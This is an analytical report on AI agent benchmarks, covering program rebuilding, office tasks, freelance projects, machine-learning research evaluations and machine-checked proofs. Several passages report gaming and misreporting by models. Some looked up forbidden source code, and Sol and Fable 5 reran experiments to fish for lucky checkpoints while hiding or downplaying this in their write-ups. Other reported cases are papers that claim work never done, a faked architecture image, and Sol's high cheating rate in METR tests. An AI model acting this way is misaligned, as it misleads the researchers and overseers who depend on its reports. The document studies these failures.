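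Passing the remaining tests may take increasing effort, at least when those tests are hidden. When a visible test fails, the agent knows which input causes the problem and can work on it directly. To fix a fault that only a hidden test would reveal, the agent must first find an input on which its program and the original differ, without knowing whether one exists. It can run both programs on random inputs and compare the results, but the rarer the difference, the more trials it takes to find.

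Running more trials doesn't necessarily add much to the bill. A small command-line program may finish in a few milliseconds, so an agent could run 100,000 comparisons in minutes without generating any text. Thinking of the right kind of input may cost more, because random changes to a tree file, for example, may never produce the unusual date annotation that exposes a fault.

No model solved any of the large programs, so even the run that cost $2,600 apparently ended with some tests still failing. It is unknown whether another $2,600 would have been enough or whether the agent had reached the limit of its ability.

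### What a perfect score would leave open

If gotree had passed all 2,001 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about one in 667 uses by the rule of three, assuming that the tests were a random sample of real use. With one failed test, the limit is about one in 426. Under the strict threshold, the first result counts as solved and the second as unsolved, although the evidence of reliability is similar.

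Both limits are too optimistic because the agent could correct its program until it passed the visible tests, so only the hidden tests provide independent evidence. If gotree has the average share of hidden tests, about 680 of its tests are hidden. Passing them all would rule out only failure rates above one in 227. Many of these tests probably examine closely related behaviour, which weakens the evidence further.

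The tests aren't a random sample of real use. Epoch AI draws them from the original programs' test suites, real-world data and inputs that a language model helped to generate. They may include more unusual cases than an ordinary user would meet, in which case the rebuilt programs would fail less often in use than in the tests. They may also omit cases that are common in a particular user's work.

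In a sample of 100 ProgramBench programs, Yang and colleagues found that their tests ran an average of 79.7% of the lines in the original code. Coverage was lower for some of the most complex programs, at 46.7% for FFmpeg and 13% for doxygen, which generates documentation from source code. More than half of FFmpeg's lines are therefore untested, and a copy could leave out what they do and still get a perfect score. Running a line once also doesn't show that it works for every value. And because the tests don't measure speed or memory use, a copy could pass them all and still run orders of magnitude slower than the original.

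Tests for everyday software have similar gaps. The developers' own suites for the same 100 programs covered an average of only 56.8% of the lines. Many of the developers' tests are unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, so Yang and colleagues also made a stricter comparison using 12 projects that test the behaviour of the whole program. For those projects, the developers' suites covered 66.1% of the lines and the generated suites covered 62.2%. The generated tests are also hard to pass by accident. After automatic checks for weak tests, a deliberately useless program passed an average of 3.7% of the generated tests, down from 18.5% without the checks.

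By the usual standards of software development, a perfect score would be good evidence that a program works. But a mature program has usually also been used for years by people who reported faults that the tests missed. The median project in ProgramBench is 7.9 years old and has had 22 contributors. An agent's copy starts without that history and may contain different faults from the original.

### Why easily checked tasks suit AI

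These benchmarks give an agent a working example of the program it must build, which few programmers have. Whenever the documentation is unclear, the agent can run the original program and see what happens. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that this helps so much because the agent can build a set of tests, improve its program against them, and repeat the process until the budget runs out. Poor decisions along the way rarely ruin the program, because the tests keep exposing the resulting faults. AI companies can also train models on such tasks more easily, since a computer can grade the results.

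The essay separates tasks that an agent can check while it works from those that only an evaluator can check afterwards. It argues that AI performance differs much more between these two groups than between the second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Opus 4.7's results are consistent with this, since it did far better in MirrorCode, where it could see most of the tests, than in ProgramBench, where it saw none. They don't prove it, because the two benchmarks also differ in their programs, their budgets and how their tests were made. ProgramBench agents could have written their own tests by querying the original program, but many explored too little or stopped too soon.

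As of March 2026, Redwood Research estimated a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas. That is roughly 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. Redwood predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon would be hours or days. Most of the gap between the two horizons comes from differences between tasks, as in METR's repeated runs. MirrorCode shows the same pattern, with small programs that every model rebuilds reliably and large ones that no model finishes.

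Agents may also benefit from having seen the original source code during training, since the target programs are open source. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed on some that had them, so memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Epoch AI accepts that it may have helped, but the screening doesn't measure how much.

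Yang and colleagues tested for memorization differently, by making agents write in a different programming language from the original. If agents were mainly reciting code, this should have lowered their scores. Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and stayed about the same for the rest. The experiment can only detect fairly literal copying, because a model that remembers how a program works could use that knowledge in any language.

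When researchers gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged violations in 20% to 36% of tasks for three of them. In most violations, the model looked up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those three models' tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the models evidently found the original code useful when they could get it.

Another objection is that the programs are easier to build than their size suggests. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argues that most of them are collections of standard functions, which an agent can write one at a time with little thought for the overall design. A toolkit with 40 commands fits that description quite well, but the agent still has to structure the whole program and make the commands work together. The objection is strongest as a warning against extending the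 result to other kinds of software. Redwood Research itself notes that programs built around difficult algorithms, or around many computers working at once, are much harder to improve piece by piece.

The essay's author also tried agents on large projects outside these benchmarks. Two easily checked software projects would each have taken people 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work. One of the resulting programs matched or nearly matched a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. The author had spent an hour or two writing instructions, and sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going.

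On an AI research task, the same set-up achieved much less. The task was to improve something that experts had already optimised well, and the results were easy to check. The agents made as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. Tests can show an agent that an idea has failed, but the agents still had trouble finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. They spent most of their time on small adjustments.

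Some parts of AI research resemble rebuilding a program. If researchers have a slow but correct version of an experiment, an agent can write a faster one and compare their results at small scale. Building well-specified internal tools is similar, as is experimenting with prompts when a cheap benchmark is available. Most machine-learning research at AI companies is different. Checking whether a change improves a full-scale training run requires expensive experiments, and other work depends on judgement about what to try and how to interpret the results.

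Redwood Research therefore expects that even very high performance on easily checked tasks would, by itself, speed up AI research only moderately before some other part of the work limited progress. The speed-up could be much larger if agents became cheap and fast enough at these tasks to make major advances through small experiments alone. Redwood is unsure how much of AI research is easily checked, and thinks companies may find ways to make more of it easy to check.

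## Office research tasks graded to an employee standard

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind MirrorCode, has also tested AI models on the work its own staff do. Little of this work comes with a test suite that an agent could use to check its work. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

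### An employer's rubric

The test grew out of an experiment by Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, in February 2026. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho proposed picking tasks that people regularly do at work, seeing how well AI does them, and checking again as models improve. AI failed all of Ho's tasks. According to gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026), it did worst on a task that sounded very simple, moving an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website.

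In the October test, each model received about as much context as a new employee would and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) define the score as the share of rubric items the work meets, where the rubric lists what Epoch would judge an employee on. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task to the model.

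The best models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but worse on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 still produced a chart too crowded to communicate much, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Models with downloadable weights did poorly even on the clearly defined tasks.

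Like Epoch's test of office work, AA-Briefcase shows a gap between partial credit and full correctness. This benchmark, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, simulates projects of several weeks, with thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of rubric items of any model tested, but met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks.

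### What the missing 35% contains

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't necessarily mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, in either time or difficulty, because they may have met mostly the easier items. For example, the models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out.

Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours and is graded on 20 equally weighted rubric items. Thirteen are easy, such as accurate figures and working links, and take three hours in total. The other seven, such as choosing the right comparison and drawing the right conclusion, take seven hours. A model that meets only the 13 easy items scores 65% after doing 30% of the work. A model that meets all seven hard items and six of the easy ones gets the same score after doing about 84% of the work.

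One mistake can also undermine the parts of a task that look finished. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment to evaluate other AI models, but it set their token limit too low, so they returned no answer in 22% of the runs. Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, so a model that reaches its limit before answering returns nothing, even if it could have solved the problem. Suppose the pilot had 100 runs, with 60 right answers, 18 wrong ones and 22 blanks. Accuracy is 60% if the blanks count as failures and 77% if they are left out. With a high enough limit, the 78 completed runs would presumably turn out the same, so accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 82%. Leaving out the blanks doesn't solve this, because harder questions probably need more reasoning and so produce more blanks. The low limit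 could even reverse a ranking by penalising models that reason at greater length.

Raising the limit means changing one number, and then someone has to repeat the affected runs and rewrite the analysis and conclusion. But Astra had seen the missing answers and explained them wrongly, and a reviewer who read only the write-up would find a plausible result about AI models.

Pilot experiments help researchers decide which ideas deserve more computing power, so in autonomous AI R&D an error like this could lead the next, more expensive round of experiments to test the wrong ideas. Models have also not yet managed to invent a training method in a separate Epoch test, which Owen describes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026).

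### The November repeat

Epoch published a second round on 17 November, less than four weeks after the first. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the employee standard. By then, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch had announced a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2 a few days earlier.

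A record on other benchmarks was therefore not enough to make a model's office work acceptable. However, the verdict alone doesn't show how much the models had improved since October, because a model that went from 65% to 95% would still have fallen short.

### Crossing the bar one task at a time

Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 already produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. This level of reliability is modest, but it is probably enough here because a person can quickly see whether a chart is acceptable and ask for another if it isn't.

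Removing tasks once a model can do them makes the average understate progress. If a model averages 65% on 11 tasks and scores 100% on a twelfth, its average over all 12 is 68%. Removing the twelfth task returns the average to 65% and lowers the count of tasks the employer could hand over from one to zero.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the employee standard helps explain why AI's economic impact has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores. Work that scores 65% can be helpful, but a person still has to evaluate it and fix each mistake. When a model reaches 100% on a task, people hand the task over to it. People can therefore start using AI for a single task suddenly, even if the model's score on that task rises smoothly.

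Whether a whole occupation changes suddenly depends on how much scores vary between tasks. Suppose every score rises by five percentage points a month. A model that starts at 65% on every task crosses the bar on all of them after seven months. If its scores are instead spread evenly from 35% to 95%, the average is still 65%, but it crosses the bar on different tasks between the first month and the thirteenth. A forecaster who knew only the average could not tell which to expect. Assuming a steady rise is probably optimistic, since the last items on a rubric may be the hardest.

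In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast between crashing waves, in which AI suddenly becomes much better at a small set of tasks, and rising tides, in which it improves more continuously across many. Even a rising tide could bring sudden adoption if AI were just below the required standard on many tasks at once. Epoch's results suggest a more staggered pattern, because the models are much closer to the standard on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

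Many employers use AI for tasks before it achieves a perfect score on them. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a fifth of workers said that AI now does all or almost all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, reported by 7.1% of respondents. This doesn't necessarily eliminate anyone's job, since most jobs consist of many tasks.

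### Paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance assignments, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* counts 240 projects, together worth more than $140,000, which took professionals over 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours each. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main score, the automation rate, as the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the paid professional's. Work that falls short of that standard gets no partial credit.

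Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic showing that Fable 5.2 had an automation rate of 41.3% by November 2026, compared with about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The record was 15.8% when the Center tested Fable 5 a few months earlier. AI can therefore do a substantial share of these projects to a professional standard, and that share is growing quickly.

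GPT-6 Astra matched the professional on about a fifth of the freelance projects but completed none of Epoch's 11 tasks acceptably. Chance could explain part of the difference. If the model had a 20.8% chance of success on each of Epoch's tasks, independently of the others, it would fail all 11 about 8% of the time. The kind of work also matters. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) describe the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks as well defined and relatively self-contained, and conclude that even high scores would not imply that AI could automate whole digital professions.

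The freelance projects also show that difficulty for AI doesn't always increase with the time a person needs. In the Center's tests, success rates didn't fall as projects got longer, so a time horizon would describe the results poorly. Models could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours.

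Epoch's models worked alone and had one attempt. The Center for AI Safety had a second AI agent review each project as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. This improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work. A similar reviewer might have questioned Astra's token limit, so Epoch's scores may understate what the same models could do in a better set-up.

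AI reviewers miss a great deal. The Center built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until it matched their verdicts on older models. The judge still ranked newer models almost correctly, but it scored them far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while the human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, although its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To catch this, a reviewer has to open and inspect the 3D model, and AI agents are still weak at operating the software this requires.

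### What an unfinished draft is worth

Epoch's score doesn't measure how much time a draft saves. In the example of the ten-hour report, both drafts score 65%, but the one that met only the easy items leaves seven hours of work, while the one that met all the hard items leaves about 1.6 hours. If an employee needs an hour to check the first draft, using it saves two hours. If checking takes four hours, using it adds an hour. The second draft saves more than four hours even if checking takes four hours.

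Evidence from real work is mixed on whether fixing AI output takes less effort than doing the task without it. METR's estimates for code suggested that repairing a patch that had passed its tests was much quicker than writing one. Prose may be harder to repair. In gu-log's account of Ho's experiment, fixing the subtle problems in an AI-written draft was harder than writing the piece from scratch.

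An editor can discard a crowded chart at a glance, while a mistaken finding like Astra's could take hours to discover. Some parts of a failed task are also useful. For example, a researcher can take a promising idea from a model's proposal and design the experiment without the model's help.

Epoch's result covers only 11 tasks at one employer with demanding standards. If a model's scores on these tasks had a standard deviation of 20 points, its average would have a standard error of about six points, so a small difference between two models could easily be due to chance. Another employer might have accepted the crowded chart. Employees' first drafts may also score below 100%, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected some human-written patches.

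## Machine-learning research from idea to result

Machine-learning research requires both the clearly defined work that agents did well in Epoch AI's office tests and the judgement they lacked. The AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected AI to take over engineering before idea generation.

In 2026, several groups tested whether agents could carry a project from idea to result. The agents rarely succeeded. But most experiments by human researchers fail too, and a rare success can be valuable if someone can recognise it among the failures.

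### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI published the first results of InnovationEval in October 2026. According to Owen, the agents had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. Post-training improves a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. For comparison, Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each worked without internet access and had 3,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by one of the processors that train AI models.

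On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But it made training much slower, and anyone using it could have used the extra time to train with another method. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times and counted only the changes within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods that were already known. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

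Newer models came out before Epoch finished its write-up. They had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they only had to carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original paper's score, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. The agents therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and executing one.

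### Improvements that come from luck

Sol and Fable 5 both repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, because the same method scores a little differently each time. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and its scores vary around the same average with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above that average, and the best of 20 about 1.9 points. A researcher who reports only the best run will therefore make the new method look better than the old one.

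The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing methods behind them. Astra's later submission did not mention SDPO, although Astra had searched the starting code for that name. Owen can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, the researchers had to check every claim themselves.

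Overstated write-ups also occur in other sciences. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for following up their own research and the conditions a follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

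Sol has also cheated in other tests. When METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. According to R&D World, METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated. Sol's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures.

### Two papers that experts rejected

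InnovationEval gave agents a metric to improve, but much research has none. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

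The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on two questions. One was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented processors for experiments. Its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

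The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran them. In a survey beforehand, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' judgement was much worse. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. In the personality project, the agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours but settled on one after five hours. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. The reviewer called this conclusion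 "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

A separate AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections the experts later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments, as they needed to.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to manipulate the grade. The agents gave up attractive claims when the data went against them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the errors each time. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The same model concealed its reruns in InnovationEval. The pressure to raise a score might explain the difference, although one run of each kind is very little evidence. Sol's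 paper had most of the same weaknesses as those by Opus 4.8, and Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have held Fable 5 back in InnovationEval. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so the rejections are weak evidence about the best agents at the end of 2026.

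### One success in fifteen runs

An earlier benchmark, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), measured how often an agent succeeds when it tries the same research problem repeatedly. *ResearchGym* took five highly rated conference papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring program and the baselines (the older methods the paper had improved on). An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 of model use to beat the strongest baseline. It tried each problem three times.

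The agent completed an average of 26.5% of the sub-tasks. To complete one, it only had to produce a valid result. It beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs.

Scores relative to the human method made the agent look better than it was. On a problem about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, its best run reached 80.4% accuracy, which is 91% of the human method's 88.0%. But the baseline it was given scored 86.8%, so after 12 hours the agent had a worse method than the one it started with.

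In the successful run, the agent worked on methods for explaining a model's predictions about time series. Its method scored 0.589 on one measure, well above the human method's 0.463, but 0.525 on the other, below even the baseline's 0.573. The reported 11.5% improvement over the baseline is the average of the two ratios to the baseline. Beating the experts on one measure is impressive for a $10 run, but a user who cared about the second measure would have been better off with the baseline.

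Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried telling the agent the main idea behind each human method. It completed more sub-tasks, but its scores stayed below the baselines, so they concluded that execution limited the agent more than ideas did. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found that Opus 4.8's engineering was sound. Progress between the models probably explains part of the difference. With twice the time and money, an agent running GPT-5.2-Codex completed 63% of ResearchGym's sub-tasks, and one running Claude Opus 4.5 completed 43%.

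### Newer agents on problems with a clear score

The best recent models outperform experts at choosing experiments, at least when they can see a reliable score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight unpublished problems, such as selecting training data and adapting trained models. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a second agent, always Opus 4.8, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard for comparison.

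Jaffe and Sherburn measure skill by how much computing time a researcher saves. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost $282 on average. The experts' attempts cost $9,123, including their pay.

The leading models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months. These rates can differ because scores tend to rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better result can correspond to many hours of computing. Newer models are also more likely to keep improving late in a long project. After the first 30 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still found an improvement, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

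None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. Most adjusted or combined published methods. Human experts given 40 hours of computing didn't invent any new components either. But in the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts behind the strongest human attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

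Jaffe and Sherburn then withheld the scoring method on four of the problems. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the much weaker Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, since the experts had worked with the score. Still, the results suggest that part of the models' advantage depends on having a score to follow.

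### Whether one success can pay for many failures

A failed experiment usually does no lasting harm, because researchers can run it on an isolated machine, cap its budget and discard the result. Experiments also vary widely in value, so one good training method could justify hundreds of useless experiments. On this view, an agent that usually fails can still automate research, and 99% reliability is the wrong standard for the work.

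If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

GPT-5's one success in 15 runs suggests a success probability of about 1/15 per run. At that rate, 44 runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, and they would cost at most $440 in model fees under ResearchGym's limit of $10 per run. Many laboratories would pay that for a publishable method.

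The calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard and every attempt is independent. But GPT-5 succeeded on only one of the five problems, and all 12 runs on the other four failed. An agent with a 10% chance on every problem has about an 88% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 20 attempts, while an agent that always solves one problem in ten and never the others gains nothing from repeated attempts.

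Attempts can also be too similar to each other. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that more than 20 runs on the problem of learning new categories used the same basic method under different names. The agents tended to pick an approach early, often one suggested by the baseline code, and then vary its details. If that approach can't work, more runs will probably fail too. Using several models or assigning each run a different approach might help.

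### Telling real results from false ones

The formula gives the chance that a success exists, but someone still has to find it. Suppose 5% of an agent's results are real improvements, and a checker accepts 90% of the real results and 10% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 results, 50 are real, and the checker accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 false ones. Only 45 of the 140 accepted results, or about 32%, are real.

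More attempts produce more real results and proportionally more false ones. After 20 attempts, the checker has a 60% chance of having accepted at least one real result and an 86% chance of having accepted at least one false one. If it accepted every real result, the share of accepted results that are real would rise only to 34%. Cutting the rate at which it accepts false results from 10% to 1% would raise that share to 83%.

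These error rates are not too pessimistic for AI checkers. In the freelance tests, the Center for AI Safety's AI judge accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human evaluators did, so at most about 35% of the projects it accepted were good. In research, *MLRC-Bench* (2025) reports that a language model's ratings of how innovative methods were did not match how well they performed.

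The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues put too much weight on their most lenient reviewing tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on this tool alone. The agents' stricter reviewer rightly rejected every draft, but both of the agents' papers were bad, so it is unclear whether it would have accepted a good one.

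Repeated runs make a checker less reliable. Suppose a useless method has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If the agent runs it five times and submits only the best run, the chance rises to 41%. Nearly all the methods that work would also pass, but the share of accepted results that are real would fall from 32% to about 11%. A checker who knows about all five runs can allow for them, which is why it matters so much that Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

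Human science has imperfect checkers too. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Science still works partly because researchers retest important results, and they can retest agents' results too. If a second check has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, 81% of the results that pass both are real. A third such check raises this to 97%. The second check may not take much work, since only 140 of the 1,000 results passed the first.

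Two copies of the same AI reviewer are not independent, so both may accept a misleading write-up. Repeating the training run from a different random starting point is a better way to check whether a score was lucky, but it won't expose a faulty scoring program.

Checks can also cost far more than attempts. Suppose each of the 1,000 attempts costs $300, about the price of an Opus 5.5 run in TasteVal, and confirming an accepted result at larger scale costs $20,000. The attempts cost $300,000 and the 140 confirmations cost $2.8 million, for a total of about $69,000 per real result. If the attempts were free, the total would fall by about a tenth. If the first checker accepted 1% of false results instead of 10%, the total would fall by more than half.

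### Which research tolerates failure

Failed attempts matter least in research when trials are inexpensive and a trustworthy score can quickly identify bad results, as when an agent speeds up existing code or tunes a small training run. The agent must not be able to tune its work to the final score, so TasteVal hid the test results from the models that chose the experiments. With a perfect checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, every accepted result is correct, and the remaining limits are the cost of attempts and whether the agent can solve the problem.

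*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of Kirgis's team, notes that companies already use agents productively to make AI systems faster and more efficient. But discovery doesn't necessarily speed up, even on problems with clear scores. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined records for seven optimisation problems, including training small language models and multiplying matrices, and found no clear acceleration as of August.

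A full-scale training run, at the other extreme, is so expensive that a team may get only one or two attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is only 19%. Small experiments can screen ideas beforehand, but a method that works in a small model may not work in a large one.

Work that other work depends on also needs to be reliable. A bug in a shared data-processing program can spoil every experiment that uses it. If a project builds on three accepted results, each with a 32% chance of being real, all three are real only about 3% of the time. Measurements, such as evaluations of how capable or safe a model is, need to be reliable too. If an agent fails to improve a score, the failure can be visible in the score, but when its job is to produce the score, as in Astra's pilot experiment with the low token limit, a wrong number may look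 as plausible as the right one.

Abandoning ideas carries a different risk, because an agent that wrongly rejects a good one is unlikely to discover the mistake. A false success attracts attention, and someone who tries to use it may find the error, but a good idea rejected after a weak test usually gets no second look. If the tests in the example detected only 30% of the 50 real improvements, the agent would discard the other 35, and its records would list them among hundreds of failed experiments.

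## Machine-checked proofs and verified software

Mathematics has nearly perfect checkers, which most machine-learning research lacks. In 2026, AI agents used them to complete two very large mathematical proofs and to prove that test programs for 123 software libraries can't crash under stated conditions. In each case the agents finished the whole proof, because a proof checker doesn't accept an incomplete one.

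### What a proof checker does

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or theorems already proved. Formalising a proof means writing out every step, including those that mathematicians usually leave for a trained reader to fill in.

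A proof with one step missing doesn't establish its theorem. Lean lets users mark a gap with the word "sorry" and continue, but the theorem then depends on an unproved assumption. If that assumption is false, the theorem may be false too, even if every other step is correct.

The share of a proof that is finished is also a poor measure of how much work remains. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. According to Anthropic, a reviewer's question two months into the checking exposed a gap, and Wiles spent a year on it, partly with Richard Taylor, before finding a way around it. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), mathematicians announced the classification of finite simple groups in 1983 with a gap that they filled only in 2004. Filling it took 1,221 pages, about 8% of the proof's roughly 15,000, so a score based on pages would have been above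 90% for two decades.

Once the kernel has accepted an intermediate theorem in a formal proof, agents can build on it without checking it again. Suppose a proof needs 29,500 intermediate theorems and an agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time. The chance that all of them are right on the first attempt is less than one in a trillion, but a checker lets the agent retry each failed proof until the kernel accepts it. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeds, the agent can complete a valid proof in about 295,000 attempts.

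Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that, for this reason, writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models. But if an intermediate statement is false, retrying doesn't help, and the agent has to change its plan.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalise its proof in Lean. He has a five-year grant for the work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed the formalisation in 11 days with 13 million lines of Lean.

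The agents' first attempts failed. They made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that members of Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) built with two collaborators. The agents used Prove2Me's graph of theorem statements and the links between them to decide what to prove next. Prove2Me also stores a plain-language description of each statement, so agents can find and reuse earlier results.

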